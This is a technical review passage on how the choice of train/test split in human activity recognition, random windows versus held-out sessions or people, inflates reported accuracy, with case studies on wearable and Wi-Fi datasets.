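# Closed-set evaluation in activity recognition: does reported accuracy reflect the activity or the person?

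## Testing on the people a model was trained on

Human activity recognition means automatically identifying what a person is doing (walking, climbing stairs, sitting down, waving) from recorded signals. The most common signals come from the accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones, watches and other wearables, which measure acceleration and rotation. Other systems use radar, electrodes over the muscles, video, or channel state information (CSI), a Wi-Fi receiver's measurement of how moving bodies and other objects change the signal before it arrives. Fitness trackers use activity recognition, and researchers have applied it to fall detection and nursing-home records.

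For nearly all these systems, researchers record volunteers performing a list of activities, train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. Hinkle and Metsis (2021), in *Model Evaluation Approaches for Human Activity Recognition from Time-Series Data*, give 5 to 50 volunteers as the typical range. Each volunteer supplies many examples, so researchers have to decide whether one person's examples may appear in both the training and test data. If they may, the score measures how well the model does on people it was trained on. Many products have to work for strangers, and models often score much lower on them. A high score on familiar people also leaves it unclear what the model has learned, a doubt that Bayik, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) raise in *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* about Wi-Fi systems that track several people at once.

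### From a recording to a score

*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) breaks the usual procedure into five steps. Sensors take readings at a fixed rate, typically 50 per second for everyday activities and 200 for fast sports. Filtering then removes artefacts, though many studies skip this step. Next, software cuts the signal into windows, short slices that usually last a few seconds. It turns each window into summary numbers called features, such as the mean and standard deviation of the acceleration. Finally, a classifier predicts the activity from the features. Neural networks usually skip the feature step and work on the raw readings.

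UCI-HAR, one of the most heavily used public datasets, contains recordings of thirty people performing six activities with a smartphone worn at the waist. The recordings are divided into 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. Each window holds 128 readings on each of nine channels, or 1,152 numbers. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, condensed each window to 153 features for the classical models and gave the neural networks the raw sequence.

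A window gets its label from an annotation of when each activity started and stopped. If the activity changes partway through a window, the common rule is to use the activity that fills most of it. *HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 29 motion-sensor datasets, avoids this problem by cutting the recording at every change of activity, and calls each resulting piece a session. In this report, "session" has a wider meaning, which is one continuous occasion of recording with the same sensor placement, room and equipment throughout.

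The model then labels windows that were not in its training data, and the researcher counts. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. It can flatter a model when some activities are rare, and they often are: in HARTH, one of the HARENA datasets, the most frequent activity has 449 times as many windows as the least frequent. A model that never recognised the rare one would lose almost nothing in accuracy. For this reason many studies report macro-F1. The F1 score of one activity balances precision (how many of the windows given that label deserved it) against recall (how many of the windows that deserved it got it):

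F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the activities, so a rare activity counts as much as a common one.

Most studies divide the data into training and test sets several times. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the k results. The method assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but windows cut from a recording of the same person on the same afternoon are not independent.

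### Two meanings of "closed-set"

From here on, closed-set evaluation means testing a model on new recordings of the people whose data trained it, so the closed set is the set of people. Unseen-subject evaluation means testing on people whose data was not used to train the model or to choose between candidate models.

Much of the literature uses "closed-set" to mean a fixed list of activities, rather than testing on the people a model was trained on. *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor* (Cortese, Solbiati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. It addresses the problem that a smart-glasses classifier trained on six activities has to label a seventh as one of the six. Open-set recognition lets the classifier label an activity "unknown". To test this, Cortese and colleagues leave one activity out of training and check whether the system flags it,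 a protocol called leave-one-activity-out.

Whether a model was trained on the test activities is independent of whether it was trained on the test subjects. A model can be tested on new people performing only activities it was trained on, or on its training volunteers performing a new activity. In a paper, "closed-set" may refer to either the activities or the people, and only the description of the split shows which.

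### Four ways to split the data

The usual splits differ in how closely the test conditions match the training conditions. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| Test data | Overlapping or neighbouring windows in training? | Same session in training? | Same person in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later windows of the same session | Only at the boundary | Yes | Yes |
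| Another session of the same person | No | No | Yes |
| An unseen person | No | No | No |

In a random window split, the researcher shuffles all windows from all people and assigns them at random, often 80% to training and 20% to testing. Each person contributes hundreds of windows, so in practice everyone appears in both sets and the evaluation is closed-set. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2024) lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splitting. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) still reports such a score, but only as an upper bound. Its system locates people in mines from a phone's magnetic readings, and on matched configurations the random-split score was 0.41 higher than the score on a held-out person.

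Holding out a later part of the same session for testing prevents test windows from falling between training windows. *TRACE* (2026), a study of activity recognition in smart homes, tests on continuous blocks of time for this reason.

Testing on a different session includes the effects of whatever changes between sessions. In *TransfHAR* (2026), ten people performed seven activities in three one-minute sessions, taking the wrist sensor off and putting it back on between sessions. The researchers trained a small classifier on one session and tested it on the other two, using each session for training in turn. This is also a closed-set evaluation, and it is close to real use for a device that each owner sets up personally.

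The standard test on unseen people is leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation. Researchers train a model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, repeat this for each person, and average the scores. LOSO makes good use of scarce volunteers, but it requires one training run per person for each model. Burzer and colleagues divided the people in each dataset into at most ten groups and held out one group at a time, which cut their benchmark from 25,688 training runs to 10,564.

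Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. When Hinkle and Metsis ran leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation on a 30-person smartphone dataset, accuracy averaged 87% but ranged from 67% to 97% depending on the person. If they had tested on a single fixed group instead, the result would have depended heavily on who was in it. LOSO also stops being a test on people the model hasn't seen if researchers use its average to decide which components of a model to keep and then report that same average, which Burzer and colleagues describe as common.

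One dataset can support several of these splits. *EgoMyo* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates hand pose and pressing force from first-person video and a wristband that senses muscle activity. The researchers recorded both hands of 50 people in two sessions, refitting the wristband for each. With these recordings, they test on held-out repetitions from the sessions used for training, on the second session after training on the first, and on 15 people left out of training.

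This order of difficulty usually holds, with some exceptions. *Neuroprobe* (2025), a benchmark of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, ranks its splits the same way, with testing within a session easiest, across sessions harder and across people hardest. But in *Towards an End-To-End System for Real-Time Gesture Recognition from Surface Vibrations* (2026), which recognises hand gestures from the vibrations they cause in a surface, accuracy on unseen people stayed above 0.93, against at most 0.941 for models trained and tested on one person. The models tested on unseen people learned from all the other participants' data, while the personal models had only one person's sessions, so the extra training data may have made up for the difficulty of recognising a new user's gestures.

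### What a random split shares between training and test

Overlapping windows can put the same readings in both the training and test data. Two windows of length W that start S seconds apart share a fraction 1 − S/W of their readings. Dehghani and colleagues slid five-second windows forward by 0.2 seconds, so each shared 4.8 seconds, or 96%, with the one before. When windows overlap by half, a random 80:20 split puts both neighbours of a test window in the training set 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the training data then contain every reading in that test window.

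Windows that do not overlap can still be nearly identical, because five seconds of steady walking look much like the next five. Hammerla and Plötz (2015) showed in *Let's (not) stick together* that adjacent segments are not statistically independent, which biases random cross-validation. When they removed the bias, scores fell significantly across various feature and classifier types, and fell most for long, repetitive activities.

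Dehghani and colleagues measured how much overlapping windows widen the gap between ten-fold random cross-validation and holding out whole people, using recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. For their two strongest classifiers, holding out people lowered the F1 score by about 10% on average with separate windows and by about 16% with overlapping ones, so overlap accounts for less than half of the loss. Pebrianto also found a gap without overlap. For one neural network, random splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.093 on KU-HAR, a dataset of 18 activities with non-overlapping windows, and by 0.033 on UCI-HAR, whose windows overlap by half. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to tell how much overlap contributed to either number.

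Tello and colleagues trained a classifier on motion and door sensors in one home, using windows of 30 sensor events that advanced one event at a time. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the per-activity accuracies) was 93.53% under a random split and 55.59% when each day's data stayed on one side of the split. The same household supplied the training and test data in both cases, so differences between people cannot explain the 38-point gap. It comes from near-duplicate windows and from whatever the windows of a single day have in common. The classifier's accuracy on taking morning and evening medicines fell from more than 88% to less than 10%.

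Windows from one session share details such as the exact position and tilt of the sensor, the furniture in the room, and the person's fatigue that day. Driver identification shows how strongly such details can affect accuracy. The task is to name the driver from the car's signals, so a model is supposed to recognise the person. In *TEMPEST* (2026), random splitting gave about 99% accuracy for every model tested. On a dataset with ten drivers, when the models were tested on separate sessions, an earlier model's accuracy fell to 17.36%, not far above guessing, and that of the paper's own model fell to 40.93%. Much of what seemed to identify the driver under the random split was specific to the particular drive.

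Switching from a random split to LOSO removes all three kinds of sharing at once, so any of them could contribute to a drop in score. Tello and colleagues criticise earlier papers for attributing the whole drop to differences between people. Burzer and colleagues took more care, deleting every training window that overlapped a held-back one before comparing scores on the test people with scores on held-back windows from the training people. They found a median gap of 15.0 points of macro-F1 over the 29 datasets and attribute it to the change of person. But the held-back windows came from the same sessions as the training windows, so part of the gap may be due to the change of session.

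A cleaner design keeps the test data fixed and varies only the training data. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, did this for detecting intense emotion from pulse signals in daily life. They set aside the last half of each person's recording days and tested three models on those days: one trained only on other people, one trained on other people plus the person's own earlier days, and one trained only on the person's earlier days. Because no test day appears in any training set, the difference between the first two models measures the effect of adding the person's own data, without inflation from neighbouring windows or shared days. In their results, the personal data contributed more to performance than large-scale pretraining on other people did.

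### Why the person matters when everyone does everything

Identity confounding occurs when a link between person and label lets a model score well by recognising the person. In medical diagnosis, for example, each patient usually has one label, sick or healthy, so a model that recognises a patient from its training data can infer the label. Activity datasets appear to avoid this problem because every volunteer performs every activity. Knowing that a window of data comes from volunteer 12 does not reveal whether they were walking or sitting.

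People differ consistently in how they walk, how hard they put their feet down and how they wear the device. A person-specific signature is a pattern that is stable for one person but not shared by others doing the same activity. Activity structure is the pattern that different people share when they do the same activity. A model tested on people it was trained on can use the signature to match a new window to that person's training windows, find the most similar activity among them, and copy its label. It needs little activity structure to do this.

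The behaviour of simple classifiers fits this account. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores every training window and labels a new window by its closest few, which under a random split often belong to the same person. A nearest-centroid classifier stores only one average per activity, pooled over everybody, so it cannot store how any one person performs that activity. In experiments by Dehghani and colleagues, nearest neighbours scored highest under random splitting but lost about a tenth of its score when tested on new people. Nearest centroid scored much lower under random splitting, and its score barely changed on new people.

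Motion signals contain enough information to tell people apart. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) presents a method that identifies individuals from their wrist movements while walking, and applies it to 15,000 participants in a US health survey. An identity probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the person from an activity model's internal features, can test whether that model has picked up such information. A successful probe shows that the features carry identity, but not that the model uses it to label activities.

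### A worked example

Invented numbers make the mechanism exact. Suppose each window yields one informative number x, and there are two equally common activities, walking (y = +1) and climbing stairs (y = −1). Let

x = y + d + e

Here y is the activity structure, d is the person-specific signature, and e is noise. The offset d stays fixed for one person doing one activity and varies across person-activity pairs with standard deviation 1, while e changes from window to window with standard deviation 0.3. Both d and e are normally distributed. The values are illustrative and don't come from a dataset.

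For an unseen person, d is unknown and acts as extra noise. The total variance is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, and the best rule is to answer "walking" whenever x is positive. This rule is right with probability Φ(1/√1.09), about 83%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaging many windows of the same walk would remove the window noise but raise the score only to Φ(1), about 84%.

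A model tested on a person from its training set may be able to identify them from other features, such as the rhythm of their stride. If it has also learned that person's average x for walking and for stairs, the best rule is to pick the activity whose average is closer to the observed x. This rule is correct with probability Φ(D/0.6), where D is the distance between the two averages, and its mean accuracy over everybody is about 95%. The gain over the general rule comes mostly from people who do not fit the general pattern. For example, someone with an offset of −1.5 for walking and +1.2 for stairs has averages of −0.5 and +0.2, the reverse of the usual order. The general rule gets about 15% of this person's windows right, and the personal rule about 88%. Roughly one person in thirteen has the averages reversed.

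Next, pick half of the people at random and swap the names of the two activities throughout their data, in training and test alike.

| | Familiar people | Unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | about 95% | about 83% |
| Names swapped for a random half of the people | about 95% | 50% |

The data in the second row contain no activity structure, but the closed-set score on the left stays the same, because the distance between a person's two averages does not depend on which activity each average belongs to. The score on the right falls to chance, because a positive x from a stranger is now equally likely to mean either activity. A researcher who has only the closed-set score cannot tell which row describes the data, and so cannot use that score to claim that the model learned anything people share.

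Adding more volunteers to the training set would not help in either row, because the newcomer's two offsets would still be unknown. A few labelled windows of each activity from the newcomer would bring the score close to 95% in both rows, since they give an estimate of the two averages. Adapting a trained model to a new user with a small amount of that user's labelled data is called calibration. It works this well here because the example assumes that a person's offsets never change. With a real sensor, the offsets may shift when the wearer takes it off and puts it on again, which only a test on another session can reveal.

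## Body-worn motion sensors and new wearers

When a model's score on familiar people comes from random cross-validation, the gap between that score and its score on strangers can overstate how much accuracy drops for a new wearer. Researchers usually treat the familiar score as a ceiling, since a system with data from its wearer should do at least as well as one without. Hammerla and Plötz argued in *Let's (not) stick together* that this reasoning fails under random cross-validation, because part of the score depends on training on the windows next to each test window. A real device never has those neighbouring windows. If someone sets up a fitness tracker on Monday and goes running on Thursday, the tracker has no labelled data from the seconds before and after each moment of Thursday's run. The random cross-validation score can therefore exceed what the system achieves in use, even for people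 whose data it was trained on.

Hammerla and Plötz proposed meta-segmented cross-validation, which groups neighbouring windows into longer blocks and assigns whole blocks to folds. In a block of twenty windows, only the first and last can have a direct neighbour in another fold. The test is still closed-set, because every person contributes blocks to both the training and test data. The lower scores that Hammerla and Plötz found on their two datasets therefore did not come from testing on new wearers.

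### Seventeen people and 33 exercises

Dehghani and colleagues also tested on people who were not in the training data. They repeated a 2014 study of window length by Oresti Baños and colleagues, which had used ten-fold random cross-validation, and changed only how the folds were formed. In the recordings, 17 people wore nine motion sensors on different parts of the body while they did 33 fitness exercises outside a laboratory, from jogging and rowing to waist bends and rope jumping. The researchers used only the acceleration signals, which they cut into windows of 0.25 to 7 seconds. They tried three sets of features: the mean alone, the mean and standard deviation, and those two with the maximum, the minimum and the rate at which the signal crosses its mean.

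Dehghani and colleagues trained four classifiers on these features: nearest neighbours, nearest centroid, a decision tree, which sorts windows through a series of thresholds, and naive Bayes, which describes each feature of each exercise by an average and a spread. Baños and colleagues had reported F1 scores that peaked at 0.99 for nearest neighbours and 0.93 for decision trees. When Dehghani and colleagues held out each person in turn, the peaks were 0.89 and 0.85. Some of that difference has nothing to do with people. When they used random folds instead, nearest neighbours peaked at 0.96, so the like-for-like fall is from 0.96 to 0.89.

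These two lost 10% to 16% on average, while naive Bayes and nearest centroid barely changed. With the richest features, naive Bayes averaged about 0.71 and nearest centroid about 0.60 under random folds, and both stayed near those levels on new people.

The four classifiers differ in how much they can store. Nine sensors with three axes each give 27 acceleration signals, and five features per signal make 135 numbers per window. A nearest-centroid model of 33 exercises therefore stores 4,455 averages, however many people take part. Naive Bayes also stores a spread for each average, so it holds about twice as many numbers. Neither can record that one volunteer does waist bends slowly. A decision tree can keep splitting until one person's version of an exercise has its own branch, so it can store personal detail, as nearest neighbours can.

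Nearest neighbours still scored 0.89 on new people, far ahead of the two classifiers whose scores had not dropped, so a small drop does not by itself make a classifier better. The flexible models had learned more of what people share and more of what is peculiar to each person, and the score from a random split combines the two.

Overlapping windows made random cross-validation a misleading way to choose window length. With separate windows, nearest neighbours and decision trees did best at 0.25 seconds and declined as windows grew longer. With windows that started every 0.2 seconds, random cross-validation favoured long windows instead. Two neighbouring windows of 0.25 seconds share only a fifth of their readings, while two of 7 seconds share 97%, so longer windows caused more duplication between training and test data. On held-out people, performance again declined as windows grew longer,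 and overlap brought no gain even though it produced almost nine times as much data.

### Adjacent seconds or different people

UniMiB SHAR, a widely used dataset that Daniela Micucci and colleagues published in 2017, shows how hard it is to tell which kind of sharing causes the drop. It contains smartphone acceleration from 30 people who performed nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall. Micucci and colleagues took a three-second window around each peak in the signal, so some windows overlap. They compared random five-fold cross-validation with LOSO for four classifiers. Random folds scored higher in every comparison on the raw signals, and they attributed this to differences in how people move. Tello and colleagues object that this explanation ignores the overlapping windows, which alone would have favoured the random folds.

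Neither side pursues another result from UniMiB SHAR. When Micucci and colleagues replaced the raw signals with the magnitude of the acceleration, random folds scored higher in only 11 of 16 comparisons. Magnitude discards the direction of the acceleration, and with it the angle at which each person carried the phone. The windows overlapped just as much as before, so if overlap alone explained the advantage of random folds, that advantage should have held up better. Carrying angle probably contributed to it, though the angle depends on the recording session as much as on the person.

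In 2018, Shuangquan Wang and colleagues built an eating detector around an accelerometer worn over the jaw muscle at the temple. Using non-overlapping windows, it reached 94.4% accuracy with random folds over everyone's data, 96.12% with one model per person, and 89% with leave-one-subject-out evaluation. Tello and colleagues read the drop as evidence that consecutive windows of a long activity resemble each other even without overlap. That is plausible, but the models behind both higher scores had also trained on data from the test person. Separating the two explanations would require splitting the data into continuous blocks of time.

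Two of their own three experiments have the problem they criticise in others, because splitting the data by person changes the neighbouring windows and the people at once. They trained a graph neural network, which treats the sensor channels as linked nodes, on PAMAP2 (nine people) and MHEALTH (ten people), both recorded with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. Under a random split, its balanced accuracy was 90.9% on PAMAP2 and 97.6% on MHEALTH. Under a split by person, it was 85.5% on both. The drop was not larger where the windows overlapped more. PAMAP2 windows shared 80% of their readings with the next and accuracy fell by 5 points, while MHEALTH windows shared half and accuracy fell by 12. Each test set had only two people, so this difference may be an accident of who they were. Only their smart-home result, where the household never changed, shows the effect of time alone.

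In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello and colleagues list 18 studies as splitting their windows at random. Three appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing*, and by the list's own counts the 18 had about 1,350 citations between them. One, by Yan and colleagues, reported 98.18% on PAMAP2 and 99.07% on MHEALTH for a graph network, and its published code shuffles the windows. The list shows how far the practice had spread but not how common it was, because Tello and colleagues collected papers that use it without counting those that avoid it. In a few cases they inferred the random split from an ambiguous description and a suspiciously high score.

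### How the score rises with overlap

Platte and colleagues measured the effect of overlap more directly in September 2026, in a study that used a phone's magnetic readings to find a person's location in a mine. The task differs from activity recognition, but it uses the same kind of windows, neural network and split. Across 1,306 models tested with a random split, precision rose with the share of readings that neighbouring windows had in common (a rank correlation of 0.39). Among models that were identical except for the step between windows, raising the step from 2 readings to 20 lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.042, and raising it to 100 lowered the score by 0.256.

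Larger steps also leave fewer windows to train on, which could lower the score without any leakage. The control for this covers only a change of step from 1 to 2, where scores on new devices and new people changed by about 0.01. Dehghani and colleagues found that a ninefold increase in overlapping windows did not improve scores on new people, which gives some further reassurance. Still, 0.256 is best read as an upper estimate of what duplication contributed.

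A more awkward finding concerns the choice of model. Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations and tested each in three ways: with a random split, on a new device, and on a new person with a new device. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher random scores tended to do worse on the new device and on the new person (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65). The phone's orientation was one cause. In one of the two mines, giving the network the roll, pitch and yaw of the phone raised the random-split score slightly, by a median of 0.010, and lowered the score on a new person by 0.174. None of the 144 matched pairs improved. Orientation reflects how somebody holds a phone, which is a good clue only while the same people are walking the tunnels. (Operators in that mine kept their own phones, so the effect may belong partly to the devices.)

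### Twenty-nine datasets under one protocol

Most of these comparisons use one to three datasets, but Burzer and colleagues trained 16 neural networks and three classical models on 29. The median drop on unseen people was 15.0 points, but it varied widely between datasets. It was 3.9 points on UCI-HAR, 37.8 on AICOS-HAR (94 people, several devices and body positions), 46.2 on RealLifeHAR, which 17 people recorded in daily life, and 50.5 on the phone recordings of WISDM-19. The small drops occurred on laboratory recordings with scripted activities and a fixed sensor position.

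UCI-HAR is therefore a poor dataset for judging how much the split matters. Pebrianto's inflation of 0.033 on it is close to the 3.9 points here, and a researcher who knew only those recordings could reasonably conclude that random splitting does little harm.

On the WISDM-19 phone recordings, average macro-F1 was about 74 for people in the training data and 24 for new people. The 51 volunteers performed 18 activities, including typing and eating soup, chips and a sandwich. A phone in a pocket registers little of the hand movement in these activities. However, each volunteer did each activity in one stretch, and the windows held back to test familiar people came from the same stretch as their training windows. The phone's exact position during those few minutes may have been enough to distinguish eating soup from eating chips for a person in the training data, but useless for anyone else.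 This explanation is inferred from the dataset's design, and recordings of the same people on another day would test it.

The choice of network mattered much less than the change of person. On a typical dataset, the middle half of the architectures lay within 4.8 points of each other, a third of the median drop for new wearers. The architecture with the best average rank was the oldest neural network in the comparison, a convolutional design from 2015.

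Dehghani and colleagues had speculated that recordings from more people would improve scores. Burzer and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of the drop and the number of people in the dataset (rank correlation −0.07), and concluded that varied recording conditions matter more. However, the datasets with many volunteers often also had awkward activities or mixed devices, so adding people to any one of them might still help.

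The windows from familiar people that produced the higher score were also used to decide when to stop training, which inflates that score slightly. On datasets with more than ten people, each test set combined several people, so the results are less informative about how badly the system can fail on one individual.

Evaluation on new people is now common. Mohammadpour and Shaeri (2026), in *HeteroWear*, used it to test whether broad pretraining helps. They pretrained a network without activity labels on eight wearable datasets, leaving out the one they would test on, then trained it on some people from that dataset and tested it on others. Mean macro-F1 over five datasets was 0.724, against 0.688 for the same network without pretraining. The largest gain, from 0.741 to 0.823, was on HHAR, a dataset built around different models of phone and watch. The average gain of 3.6 points is useful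 but small compared with the typical 15-point drop on new people.

### A test participant who was already in the training data

Splitting data by participant number ensures that a model is tested on new people only if each number stands for a different person. For *IMU-Bench*, a benchmark of ten wrist-sensor tasks, Li, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) compared the contents of the files in OpenWatch, a dataset of small finger and hand gestures, and found that its 50 participant numbers belonged to 43 people. Another 35 numbers held mirror-image copies of real participants' recordings, which the dataset's creators had added as extra training data.

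In the split that came with OpenWatch, test participant 48 was a byte-for-byte copy of training participant 46. Every model that Li and colleagues trained was most accurate on this participant, with 88% to 100% of clips correct, against 38% to 88% for the other five test participants, but removing the copy changed macro-F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

The two results are compatible because the copy supplied only 8 of the 99 test clips. A 30-point advantage on 8% of the clips can raise overall accuracy by only about 2.5 points. The change is therefore small because the copy made up little of the test, and it doesn't measure how much a model gains on a person from training on that person's data. In a random window split, the model has that advantage for everyone in the test set.

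The episode also shows how noisy scores on small test sets are. When Li and colleagues merged the duplicates and drew a new split, the score of one version of their model fell from 64.7 to 54.2, while two others rose, from 57.0 to 64.7 and from 54.8 to 60.8. The new test set had five people, and their individual differences affected the scores more than the leak did.

Testing on people seen in training had a larger effect in another part of the benchmark, which estimates body movement from a single wrist sensor. The benchmark splits recordings from the Nymeria dataset by session, so all 82 people in the test sessions also appear in training. Li and colleagues asked whether learning one task, such as estimating full-body pose, helps with another, such as tracking the wearer's path. They then repeated the experiment with a separate third of the participants for each task. Five of the six gains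 shrank to roughly half their size, and the sixth became a loss. For example, learning full-body pose first had reduced path-tracking error by 20.1%, but now reduced it by 11.3%. Each task also had only a third of the data, which may account for some of the shrinkage.

Volunteers usually all perform every activity, but not in one of the benchmark's activity tasks, which uses 70 wrist recordings of 60 hand activities from TransfHAR. Ten people took part, but 53 of the activities had a single performer each, and the other seven had two to four. Activity is therefore confounded with identity, and a model that recognised the wearer could cut the candidates from 60 to about seven. No split by person is possible, so Li and colleagues trained on the first 80% of each recording and tested on the rest, and they warn that this does not measure the same thing as a split by person. Their network reached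 a macro-F1 of 86.1 on this task, against 60.3, 72.4 and 36.8 on the three activity datasets with new people. Its average over all four is 63.9, and without TransfHAR it would be 56.5.

### Training a network to discard identity

If a network does badly on new wearers because it relies on personal signatures, preventing it from using them should help. One way to try this is adversarial training, which adds a second network, the discriminator, that learns to identify the wearer from the first network's internal features. Meanwhile, the first network learns to recognise activities from features that the discriminator cannot use to identify the wearer.

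Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, gave the discriminator an unusual task. It receives the features of two windows that always show the same activity and has to decide whether they come from the same person. The recognition network then adjusts its features so that two different people look like one. Formally, for windows a and b from different people, it tries to reduce

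L = −log D(F(a), F(b))

where F(a) and F(b) are the features of the two windows and D is the probability the discriminator assigns to "same person". The loss is small when the discriminator is confidently wrong.

Training has three stages. For the first 20 passes through the data, the network learns to compress and reconstruct the sensor signal. For the next 10, it also learns to predict the activity labels, while the discriminator learns its task without yet influencing the features. For the last 150, the two networks train against each other. The reconstruction and activity goals still apply, so the network cannot defeat the discriminator by removing all information from its features.

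The researchers tested each version with LOSO on eight people from PAMAP2, ten from MHEALTH and 17 from REALDISP, the fitness recordings that Dehghani and colleagues had used. They also put two older discriminators into the same system. One identifies the person, and the other predicts whether two windows come from the same person, without holding the activity constant. The table gives macro-F1 on new people.

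| Training | PAMAP2 | REALDISP | MHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity labels only | 0.744 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Labels and reconstruction, no adversary | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.888 |
| Adversary names the person | 0.787 | 0.939 | 0.889 |
| Adversary compares people, any activity | 0.764 | 0.945 | 0.901 |
| Adversary compares people, same activity | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.907 |

Adding the new adversary raised scores by 4.1 points on PAMAP2, 5.5 on REALDISP and 1.9 on MHEALTH. The complete system beat plain training by 12 points on PAMAP2, but almost 8 of those came from the earlier stages, before any attempt to remove identity.

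There are two reasons to treat even these gains with care. First, scores varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.14 on PAMAP2. If that is the spread between people, as is usual for LOSO, the average over eight people is uncertain by about 0.05, which is more than the gain. A person-by-person comparison would be more precise, since both versions were tested on the same people, but Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues give only averages and spreads for this step. Second, the version without an adversary stops training after the second stage, so the full system also had 150 more rounds of training on activity recognition. A run of the same length with the adversary switched off would separate the two effects. When the researchers varied the weight of the adversarial term on PAMAP2, accuracy changed by less than one or two points. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also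 mean that the term contributed little.

The older discriminators are a useful comparison because they had the same long final stage. Both beat the version with no adversary on REALDISP, by 3.0 and 3.5 points, but did worse than it on PAMAP2, by 3.6 and 5.9 points. Removing identity can therefore reduce accuracy on new people, probably because it also removes activity information. If some people in the training data run more than others, features that reveal running also help identify the person, and an adversary that ignores the activity penalises those features. Comparing people only within the same activity avoids that penalty.

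The same tests include METIER, a 2020 system by Ling Chen and colleagues that takes the opposite approach and learns to recognise the wearer and the activity together. A 2022 system by Sungho Suh and colleagues uses an adversary to remove the wearer's identity. On new people, METIER scored 0.754 on PAMAP2 and 0.825 on MHEALTH, while the adversarial system scored 0.765 and 0.828. The adversarial system had a clear lead only on REALDISP, 0.928 to 0.810, and the two systems differ in other respects too.

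If much of the difficulty comes from the new wearer, discarding personal signatures should bring only modest gains. Doing so can stop a network from relying on how its training volunteers moved, but it cannot show how a new wearer moves. In the example with walking and stairs, the new wearer's offsets were unknown, and no treatment of the training data could have revealed them.

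## Wi-Fi recognition of several people at once

A wrist sensor records only its wearer, but a Wi-Fi receiver picks up everyone in the room. When two people move at the same time, their effects on the signal combine, and a system that reports what each person is doing must also work out who is who. A network trained on wearable data can learn identity as a side effect of learning activities, but most multi-person Wi-Fi systems make identity part of the label, so the network has to learn it.

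Bayik and colleagues measured how much this requirement reduces performance on new people. They trained one network to name each person's activity and another to count how many people were doing each activity, kept everything else the same, and compared the two on people who had contributed no training data.

### Six people in three rooms

The recordings come from the WiMANS dataset (Huang, Li et al., 2024). Six volunteers aged 26 to 29 took part in a classroom, a meeting room and an empty room. Each three-second sample contains between zero and five of them, all walking, turning around, jumping, waving, lying down, picking something up, sitting down, standing up or standing still. One computer sent 1,000 packets per second to another, which logged the CSI for 270 combinations of antenna pair and radio frequency. Half of the 11,286 samples use the 2.4 GHz band and half use 5 GHz.

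Huang and colleagues split each room's samples at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. At 5 GHz, the best model in each room identified who was present with 97.6% to 99.9% accuracy, but the best accuracy for activities was only 62% to 65%. A model that always answers "absent" would score 58%, because on average only 2.53 of the six people are present. The weakest models in the benchmark scored about 57%. Bayik and colleagues use macro-F1 because always answering "absent" gives such high accuracy.

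Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between identity and activity accuracy to activities being finer-grained. The way the data were recorded may be another reason. The volunteers worked in groups with fixed members, and each group recorded 99 samples in one room on one band. A random split puts about 80 of these in the training data. If each group recorded its samples in a single session, as the procedure suggests, a model could recognise the session from details such as the position of the chairs and infer who was there. The near-perfect identification scores may therefore reflect the session as much as anyone's body or movements.

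The activities have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues wrote five scripts of 99 lines, and each line gives an activity and a place to do it. An experimenter announced a line number, and each volunteer performed that line of their own script. Scenes with five people always use all five scripts, so line 25 produces the same five activities in the same five places whoever takes part. Three groups of five went through the scripts in each room on each band. For a five-person test scene, a random split will therefore nearly always leave a recording of the same activities in the same places in the training data, with the roles assigned differently.

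*WiFi-based Multi-user Activity Recognition via User-Conditioned Spatial Attention* (Yuan, Liu and Pan, 2026) reported about 93% accuracy with five people present, on a random 9:1 split. The network learns a vector for each enrolled person and uses it to choose which parts of the signal to emphasise for that person. Without these vectors, accuracy in the meeting room fell from 93.30% to 88.71%. The design assumes that everyone in the room has enrolled, because a stranger has no vector. The split is also a problem. Each five-person scene was performed three times, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two performances of a test scene is in the training data. A network could do well by recognising the group and the script line, which together determine who did what. This is an inference from the recording plan, and keeping whole script lines out of training would test it.

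### Naming people and counting activities

Bayik and colleagues gave both of their networks the same input. They arranged the signal's strength as a picture, with time on one axis and the 270 channels on the other, and shrank it to 270 by 270 pixels. ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image-recognition network pretrained on photographs, turned each picture into 768 features. The two networks differed only in their last layer and training objective.

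The naming network has a slot for each of the six enrolled people. For each slot, it scores the nine activities and "absent", and the highest score is its answer. The counting network estimates how many people are doing each activity, and the researchers round the estimates to whole numbers. Its training labels contain no names, so a scene with two people walking and one sitting down has the same label whoever they are.

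To compare the two, Bayik and colleagues convert the named predictions into counts by adding up the slots assigned to each activity. If person 1 and person 5 are walking and person 3 is sitting down, the true counts are two for walking, one for sitting down and zero for the rest.

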